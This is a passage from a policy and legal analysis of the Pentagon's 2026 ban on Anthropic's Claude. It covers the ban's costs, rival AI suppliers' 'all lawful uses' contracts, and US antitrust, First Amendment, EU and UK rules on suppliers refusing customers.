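Contractors had a harder decision because Hegseth's post threatened their own business with the military. Several law firms advised clients to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic. Trade associations told Lin that contracts had ended, partnerships had frozen, and companies did not know what to do about products already built partly with Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that defence contractors had begun to reassess their use of Claude before the injunction, and that many were looking to stop using it.

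That pressure continued after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, even though the surviving designation covers only work for the Pentagon. Lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) complained that the decision had left contractors more uncertain. (CCIA is a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court.)

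Dropping Claude everywhere can be a sensible precaution for a Pentagon contractor, even though the law lets it keep using Claude in its civilian business. For example, a hypothetical contractor earns $300 million a year from the Pentagon and saves $2 million a year by using Claude in its civilian business. If it sees a 1 percent chance that it will mistakenly let Claude into its Pentagon work and lose a year of that business, its expected loss is $3 million, so it would be better off without Claude.

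### What the ban cost Anthropic

Anthropic predicted that the full ban would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50 to 100 percent, and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. It made these forecasts while seeking an injunction. The government did not rebut them, but nobody could test them because the court granted the injunction.

The documented losses are smaller. One partner, which paid Anthropic several million dollars a year, replaced Claude with a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with what the company described as "deep fear, confusion, and doubt", and investors raised similar concerns. The court record does not show how many of those customers left.

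Anthropic reported annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, of $14 billion in February and more than $30 billion in early April. The Pentagon contract was worth at most $100 million a year on average, less than 1 percent of the February figure.

The government cited Anthropic's growth as evidence that the ban had not damaged its reputation. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had suspended the measures. Her reasoning is good for the summer but weaker for the spring, because every part of the ban was in force for roughly half the time between the February and April figures. Still, large customers can take months to leave, and Anthropic might have grown even faster without the ban.

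The section 4713 designation has never been suspended, so Anthropic's later growth shows that the company can thrive without the Pentagon's business, but not that it could have survived Hegseth's broader bar. That bar might have cut Anthropic off from the cloud companies that run its models.

The dispute may also have attracted customers. In its April order, the D.C. Circuit quoted Amodei telling his staff that the public saw them as "the heroes" and that Claude had reached second place in the App Store. Anthropic could not have counted on this popularity when it refused. If it lasts, other suppliers with many consumer customers may find that public defiance hurts them less than the Pentagon intended.

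### The terms that rival suppliers accepted

Hegseth had told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, and several accepted some version of its "all lawful uses" clause. Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to it for classified work a few days before Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI announced an agreement for the classified networks within hours of the ban.

OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for "all lawful purposes" but said its contract still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and using the AI to independently direct autonomous weapons. The weapons limit applies where law or Pentagon policy already requires human control. Within days, after criticism from the public and its own staff, OpenAI announced that it had added an explicit ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. It also said intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) would need a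 separate agreement.

Anthropic had set its limits to prohibit some uses that the law allows. A limit that only repeats existing law gives a supplier much less control over how its model is used. If Pentagon policy lets a weapon choose its own targets in some situations, OpenAI's contract appears to let the Pentagon use its model for that, while Anthropic's limits would not. OpenAI says its contract holds the Pentagon to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so loosening those rules later should not expand what the military may do with the model.

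In practice, OpenAI may have kept more control than Anthropic had. OpenAI's models run only in the cloud, with its own safeguards, and its engineers with security clearances stay involved. Anthropic could not see or stop what the military did with Claude. A safeguard that can block a request offers some protection even if the contract behind it is weak, though Amodei called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater" in a memo to his staff.

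OpenAI's arrangement is also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. If restrictions built into a model make its supplier a risk, a supplier that runs its own safeguards on the Pentagon's requests should be at least as risky. The Pentagon could answer that OpenAI had accepted the principle that the government decides what is lawful, but that answer concerns trust and contract terms and has little to do with how the technology works.

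Google's Gemini had been available on the Pentagon's unclassified GenAI.mil platform since December 2025. In April 2026 The Information reported that Google had also agreed to classified use for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement reportedly described mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without proper human oversight as unintended uses, but gave Google no right to veto lawful operations. In May the Pentagon announced classified agreements with a larger group including Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia.

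The Pentagon obtained the clause from most of the suppliers it needed within about three months. The ban on Anthropic may have helped, since suppliers could see what had happened to a company that refused. But xAI agreed before the ban, and OpenAI was already negotiating when Trump announced it, so fear of similar treatment cannot explain every agreement. Some suppliers probably agreed because they were competing for the work.

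### Replacing Claude on military systems

The Pentagon gave its branches up to 180 days to remove Claude, far longer than civilian agencies had taken to block it. Its order called for removal "as soon as practical", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), and the time limit expired on 1 or 2 September.

The removal of Claude seems to have gone slowly. The D.C. Circuit wrote in April that the Pentagon had cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and begun removing Claude from its systems. But in the San Francisco case the government argued that it had not terminated Anthropic's federal contracts, and Lin was still addressing that argument on 27 August, less than a week before the deadline. The two statements may refer to different contracts, since Anthropic dealt with many agencies, often through other companies. Lin said the remaining contracts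 had survived because of her injunction.

OpenAI could sign a contract within hours, but the Pentagon had allowed itself six months for the remaining work. The military had to test and approve each replacement, and contractors had to rebuild the products that contained Claude. The Pentagon has not publicly shown that it finished on time. Replacing Claude therefore took at least several months for some systems, even with several willing suppliers and the president's full backing.

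Anthropic made the delay easier for the government by offering to keep supplying Claude during the transition. If it had stopped at once, the Pentagon would have had to do without Claude in the middle of a war or invoke the Defense Production Act to restore access. Anthropic gave up that leverage in advance, which makes the Pentagon's fear that it would abandon the troops seem less justified.

### The agencies that wanted Mythos

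On 7 April, less than six weeks after the ban, Anthropic announced the limited release of Mythos. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it later gave government partners access. Ten days after the announcement, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on it. Anthropic described the talks as "productive and constructive".

Lin cited news reports that the White House budget office was preparing rules to let agencies use Mythos. NASA and the NSA had reportedly begun to deploy it. NASA had cut off at least some of Anthropic's services around the end of February, so it returned to Anthropic within about seven weeks, as Lin's injunction allowed.

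The NSA's case is harder to explain because the agency is part of the Pentagon, and Hegseth had determined that Anthropic's products posed a risk to the Pentagon's systems. No court had suspended the section 4713 designation. The NSA may not have broken any rule, since the 180-day removal period was still running. Officials may also have considered Mythos safe for examining software on isolated computers but not for running military operations. The government did not give Lin this or any other explanation for seeking help from a company it considered an intolerable risk.

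Officials had a practical reason to ask, since Mythos could help them repair government systems before attackers had a similar model. OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's contract terms and could take over much of what Claude had done, but they had no model like Mythos. The government therefore needed Anthropic more, even as it tried to do without the company.

The ban gave the government little control over what Anthropic would sell. The government could stop buying from the company, and it came close to scaring off the company's other customers, but Anthropic kept its two limits. An order under the Defense Production Act might have forced Anthropic to supply Claude without those limits, but Hegseth never issued one. Such an order could also have made Anthropic an unwilling supplier at a time when it was offering free help with its newest model and the government depended on its engineers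 to train the next one.

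## What the law lets a supplier refuse and a government demand

Neither court in the Anthropic cases doubted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. A private supplier has much the same freedom to choose its customers. American competition law restricts that freedom only in narrow cases, and the First Amendment restricts officials who use a supplier to silence someone else. European and British law gives customers more protection, but mostly when they want to leave a supplier rather than when it wants to drop them.

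### Refusing customers under US competition law

Parler's failed antitrust claim concerned an alleged agreement between two companies. Section 2 of the Sherman Act forbids a company acting alone to monopolise a market or try to. Having a monopoly is lawful unless the company gained or kept it by unfair means, rather than through a better product, business skill or luck.

A refusal to sell can be an illegal way to monopolise a market. From 1933 to 1948 the Lorain Journal was the only local business carrying news and advertising in Lorain, Ohio. When a small radio station opened nearby, the newspaper refused advertisements from anyone who also advertised on the station. The US Supreme Court held in 1951 that this was an illegal attempt to monopolise.

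In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court went further and upheld a verdict against a company that had stopped cooperating with a rival. The company owned three of the four ski areas at Aspen, Colorado, and for years had sold a joint ticket with Highlands, which owned the fourth. It repeatedly demanded a larger share of the proceeds, then ended the ticket. Highlands in effect offered to buy the company's lift tickets at full retail price, but the company refused even that. Highlands' market share fell to 11 percent by the 1980–81 season. A jury put its losses at $2.5 million, which the trial court tripled.

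The trial judge had told the jury that even a monopolist may refuse to deal with a rival if it has a valid business reason, and the jury evidently found none. A company that turns down sales at its own full price probably expects to earn more later, once the rival is weaker.

The U.S. Supreme Court limited this exception in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004). Congress had ordered established phone companies to share their networks with new competitors. Verizon did not fill many of its competitors' orders in New York, and regulators made it pay $3 million to the Treasury and $10 million to the competitors. A law firm that bought its phone service from one of those competitors, AT&T, then sued Verizon under section 2 and lost.

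The Court placed *Aspen* "at or near the outer boundary" of section 2 liability. The ski company had begun cooperating voluntarily, presumably because it was profitable, while Verizon shared its network only because Congress required it to. The ski company also refused to sell its rival a product it already sold to the public, whereas Verizon's rivals wanted access to internal parts of its network that it did not otherwise sell.

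The justices also warned more generally that companies may invest less if they have to share what they build, and that their rivals may not bother to build anything. They added that a judge who orders a company to deal with a rival has to set the price and supervise the arrangement, which courts do badly. Creighton and Jacobson (2012) point out that *Aspen* had been unanimous, yet even the three justices who wrote separately in *Trinko* did not defend it.

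An AI or cloud customer would rarely qualify for the *Aspen* exception. The customer would have to show that its supplier has monopoly power, competes with it, and gave up a profitable voluntary arrangement without a valid business reason. In slides for a Yale course, Collins (2014) adds that the refusal must help the supplier gain or preserve its monopoly. Parler, for example, did not compete with AWS, which had only about a third of the cloud market.

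Windsurf's situation is closer to the facts of *Aspen*. Anthropic had supplied Windsurf voluntarily, Windsurf was willing to keep paying, and its coding tool competed with Claude Code. But Anthropic competed with several other model developers, so Windsurf would have struggled to prove monopoly power. Anthropic could also have cited its shortage of computing capacity as a business reason.

Nvidia has most of the market for AI accelerators, so it is the supplier most likely to have monopoly power. If it delayed chips to customers because they had met with other chipmakers, *Lorain Journal* would be the closer precedent, because Nvidia would be using its supply to keep buyers from dealing with rivals. A plaintiff would first need proof of such a delay, and nobody has published any.

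### When an official's request becomes coercion

The First Amendment binds governments, not private suppliers. Apple can reject an app because it dislikes the app's message, and Amazon can drop a website for the same reason. The creator of ICEBlock therefore sued the officials who had contacted Apple rather than Apple.

Officials may criticise a company's customers and urge it to drop them. In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court explained when they go too far. Maria Vullo regulated insurers and banks in New York. According to the National Rifle Association (NRA), she met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's in February 2018 and told them about various breaches of insurance law. She allegedly said she would be less interested in breaches unrelated to the NRA if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Lloyd's agreed, and in April she sent insurers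 and banks letters encouraging them to review their ties to such groups.

All nine justices held that the NRA's allegations against Vullo, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment. A plaintiff has to show conduct that someone could reasonably understand, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Courts consider the official's words and tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. No single factor is decisive. Vullo could still prosecute real violations and say what she thought of the NRA.

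The justices treated an offer of leniency like a threat, which matters for technology companies because they often want something from the government. An official who promised a company tariff relief for removing a critic's app could violate the First Amendment, just as one who threatened a new tariff could.

By these standards, Congressman Ro Khanna's public call for Amazon to suspend Parler was persuasion, because he had no power to fine or prosecute Amazon. Attorney General Pam Bondi's demand that Apple remove ICEBlock was closer to coercion, because she ran the department that prosecutes federal crimes, though she is not known to have made an explicit threat.

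### Proving that the government caused a removal

A plaintiff also has to link the official pressure to what the supplier did, which is often harder. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2024), two states and five social-media users sued dozens of officials and agencies, alleging that the government had pressed social networks to suppress posts about COVID-19 and elections. A lower court ordered officials not to coerce or significantly encourage the networks to remove lawful speech.

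The justices threw out that order by six votes to three because none of the plaintiffs had standing, the right to bring the case. The networks had their own reasons to remove false claims and had begun doing so before much of the contact with officials. The plaintiffs needed to show that a particular official had pressed a particular network about a topic before it suppressed posts by one of them on that topic, and most could not. The health activist Jill Hines had the best evidence, but Facebook had restricted her posts before nearly all its relevant contacts with officials.

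The plaintiffs also wanted an order covering future conduct, so they had to show a substantial risk that the harm would happen again. By the time Hines sued in 2022, the officials were contacting the social networks much less. An order against the officials also would not have restored her posts, since Facebook could have kept applying the same policies by choice.

*Murthy* would make it hard to sue over Parler's removal, for instance, because Amazon had complained about violent posts for seven weeks before Khanna spoke. In *Rosado v. Bondi*, the Illinois case over the Eyes Up app and a Chicago Facebook group, the plaintiffs had a much clearer link between government pressure and removal. Bondi had publicly announced that Facebook removed the group after "outreach" from her department. The plaintiffs won a preliminary injunction 50 days after requesting it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation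 Clearinghouse's entry on the case.

Bondi's announcement helped the people whose speech she wanted removed, because a developer may never learn enough to sue if an official makes the same request privately and the company cites its own rules. Calvert (2026), in *Online Speech and Jawboning Hypocrisy*, noted that President Trump had himself condemned this kind of pressure in an order on his first day back in office.

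Pressure on a supplier over its own speech is easier to trace, because the government acts against the company directly. FIRE's *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026), filed with other free-speech and technology groups, argued that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's rights by punishing it for its public statements and by trying to make it change what Claude will say or refuse to do, which the groups consider a form of expression.

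The second argument cannot require the government to buy software it finds unsuitable, so it works better against penalties that extend to the supplier's other customers. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) made the related objection that the Pentagon had turned a dispute over contract terms into a finding that affected the whole industry.

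The First Amendment offers much less protection when a government acts through a valid law. The Supreme Court upheld the law against TikTok, and Apple and Google had to obey it until officials promised not to enforce it.

### The European and British rules

The European Commission designated Apple and Google as "gatekeepers" for their app stores in September 2023 under the EU's Digital Markets Act. Both must give developers fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory access terms, publish those terms and offer a way to settle disputes. They must also let users install apps from other stores, though they may take proportionate steps to protect the phone. A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover.

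These duties could help a developer whose app is removed for commercial reasons, or is removed while similar apps stay in the store. They wouldn't force Apple to carry every lawful app, because a fair rule can still exclude some of them. In Europe, a developer in ICEBlock's position could try another store, but the app would still be subject to Apple's checks.

| Rule | Applies from | What it gives a dependent business |
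|---|---|---|
| EU regulation on platforms and businesses | 12 July 2020 | Reasons, and usually 30 days' notice, before an app store or marketplace ends its account |
| Digital Markets Act, app stores | 7 March 2024 | Fair terms of access and other routes to users |
| Data Act, changing cloud provider | 12 September 2025 | A right to move its data and applications, with help from the old provider |
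| UK powers over Apple's and Google's mobile platforms | 22 October 2025 | Whatever specific duties the regulator imposes |
| Data Act, end of switching charges | 12 January 2027 | No fee for moving to another provider |

The Digital Markets Act can also cover clouds. In November 2025 the Commission opened investigations into whether to designate AWS and Microsoft's Azure as gatekeepers. Neither meets the Act's numerical thresholds, but the Commission can still designate a service that businesses depend on to reach their customers. In June 2026 it reached a preliminary view that both should be designated, describing them as the largest and second-largest clouds in the EU, according to The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026).

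The Commission had a draft decision and planned to make the designations final in November, according to a Bloomberg story cited in Stan (2026), *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*. It does not appear to have announced a final decision since. The two companies would have six months to comply once the designations were final.

Designating a cloud service as a gatekeeper under the EU's Digital Markets Act would give its customers less protection than app developers get. The Act's duty to offer fair terms of access covers app stores, search engines and social networks, but not cloud services. A cloud customer would mainly gain easier access to its data and fewer obstacles to leaving. The Commission is separately examining whether the Act's duties suit cloud computing, and could propose changes.

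Under the Data Act, a provider can require no more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to switch to another provider. It then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. The customer may extend this period once. The provider must keep the service running during the move and leave the data available for at least 30 days afterwards. Until January 2027, it may charge no more than the move costs it.

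All of this begins when the customer asks to leave. If the provider wants to drop the customer, a different part of the Data Act may help. It presumes that certain terms one business imposes on another are unfair, and therefore not binding. These include terms that let the supplier terminate at unreasonably short notice, considering how easily the customer could switch, and terms that stop the customer from getting a copy of its own data. The rule covers terms about data, so lawyers will probably dispute how much of a hosting contract it reaches. It lets a supplier terminate quickly on "serious grounds", and Amazon would certainly have argued that Parler's violent posts met that standard.

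Britain's approach is more flexible. Since January 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has been able to write rules for companies it designates as having strategic market status. Those rules can require fair terms, forbid discrimination, or make the company explain important changes and give reasonable notice. The CMA gave Apple and Google this status for their mobile platforms in October 2025. In February 2026 both offered commitments to review and rank apps fairly.

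In July 2025 a CMA inquiry recommended investigating whether AWS and Microsoft should have strategic market status in cloud services. The CMA has since opened its investigation into Microsoft's business software, but neither company is known to have that status for its cloud. British cloud customers therefore still depend mostly on their contracts.

None of these rules would have helped Windsurf much. The Digital Markets Act's list of services does not include AI models. Even if the Data Act covers API access, Windsurf had little to move to another provider, because it had lost access to Claude itself.

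### Switching when no rival has capacity

A customer's right to leave a supplier is worth little if no other supplier can take them on. Suppose a European company rents 10,000 GPUs from a cloud provider and earns $500,000 a day from the service they run. The provider demands new terms, and the company decides to leave. Three other clouds have 2,000 suitable GPUs free between them and can supply the other 8,000 in nine months.

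Under the Data Act, the company will pay nothing to move its data from January 2027. If it has 5 million gigabytes and the provider used to charge 5 cents per gigabyte, that saves $250,000. But if the company moves at once, for 270 days it can run only a fifth of its service. If its revenue falls in proportion, it loses $400,000 a day, or $108 million in all.

The company could use its right to extend the changeover and stay with the old provider until the new GPUs arrive, but only while the provider has to keep serving it. If the provider can lawfully end the contract first, the threat is nearly as strong as it was before the Data Act. A customer with modest needs, like Epic Games, can leave much more easily.

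### A duty to serve, or only to give notice

Some critics would treat infrastructure suppliers as *common carriers*, like the railways and telephone companies that have traditionally had to serve everyone on reasonable terms. In 2021 Justice Clarence Thomas, writing separately in a case about Trump's Twitter account, suggested that legislators might treat some digital platforms the same way.

The case for a duty to serve is strongest for basic hosting. Few people assume that Amazon agrees with the websites on its servers, just as nobody holds a phone company responsible for a caller's opinions. Six other hosts also refused Parler in the same week. When every supplier refuses, a lawful publisher can lose its audience without a court finding that it did anything wrong. A duty to serve would also make quiet government pressure less effective, because a supplier could answer that the law forbade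 it to drop the customer.

The duty would also protect abusive customers. Common carriers can refuse illegal uses, but much harassment is legal in the United States, or can be proved illegal only through a long court case. Cloudflare would probably have had to keep protecting Kiwi Farms while the site's members kept harassing people. Microsoft might have had to keep storing Unit 8200's intercepted calls unless someone could show that the storage was unlawful.

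A duty to supply every lawful use would have larger consequences for AI models. Developers would have to give every customer roughly what the Pentagon demanded of Anthropic. They would also lose their fastest way to stop misuse, which is to close the account. They can do this when a pattern of requests looks like preparation for a cyberattack, long before they could prove it in court. If they had to keep serving the customer until they had proof, an attacker could finish the attack before being cut off.

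U.S. courts might strike down such a law anyway. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social network's choices about which posts to show as the network's own expression. A host that only stores files has a weaker claim to expression, but a developer that trains a model to refuse certain requests could make much the same argument as FIRE made for Anthropic.

Under a duty to serve, someone would have to decide what price is reasonable, whether a slow delivery was a disguised refusal, and which customer goes first when chips are short. In *Trinko*, the justices thought judges unsuited to this work but praised the regulators who had done it. New York's commission made Verizon report on its performance every day. Enforcing a duty to serve on Nvidia or Amazon would need an agency with similar access to their order books.

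A more modest proposal is to require a notice period. The supplier could still drop any customer, but the customer would have time to move. This would help customers like Windsurf, since Anthropic had no safety reason to act within days. OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days' notice, which suggests that a model developer can accept a longer period, at least when it expects no immediate harm.

It is hard to decide when a supplier may act without notice. The EU's regulation on app stores and marketplaces exempts suppliers from giving notice if they can show repeated breaches of their terms, and Amazon would probably have relied on such an exemption against Parler. Without any exemption, a customer caught using a model to train a competing one could spend the 30-day notice period copying as much as possible. The Commission proposed repealing the EU regulation in November 2025, as part of simplifying its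 digital rules.

A workable rule could let a supplier block dangerous material or activity immediately but require notice before it closes the rest of the account. It could also require the supplier to state its evidence and give the customer their data. Where the dangerous material or activity is hard to separate from the rest, as on a social network, the supplier would still have to choose between cutting off too much and too little.

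Thirty days to find another supplier would help a website more than it would help a company that needs thousands of GPUs and might wait nine months for them. A duty to allow that time would not have kept the ICC prosecutor's mailbox open, because American sanctions override a supplier's duties to its customers.
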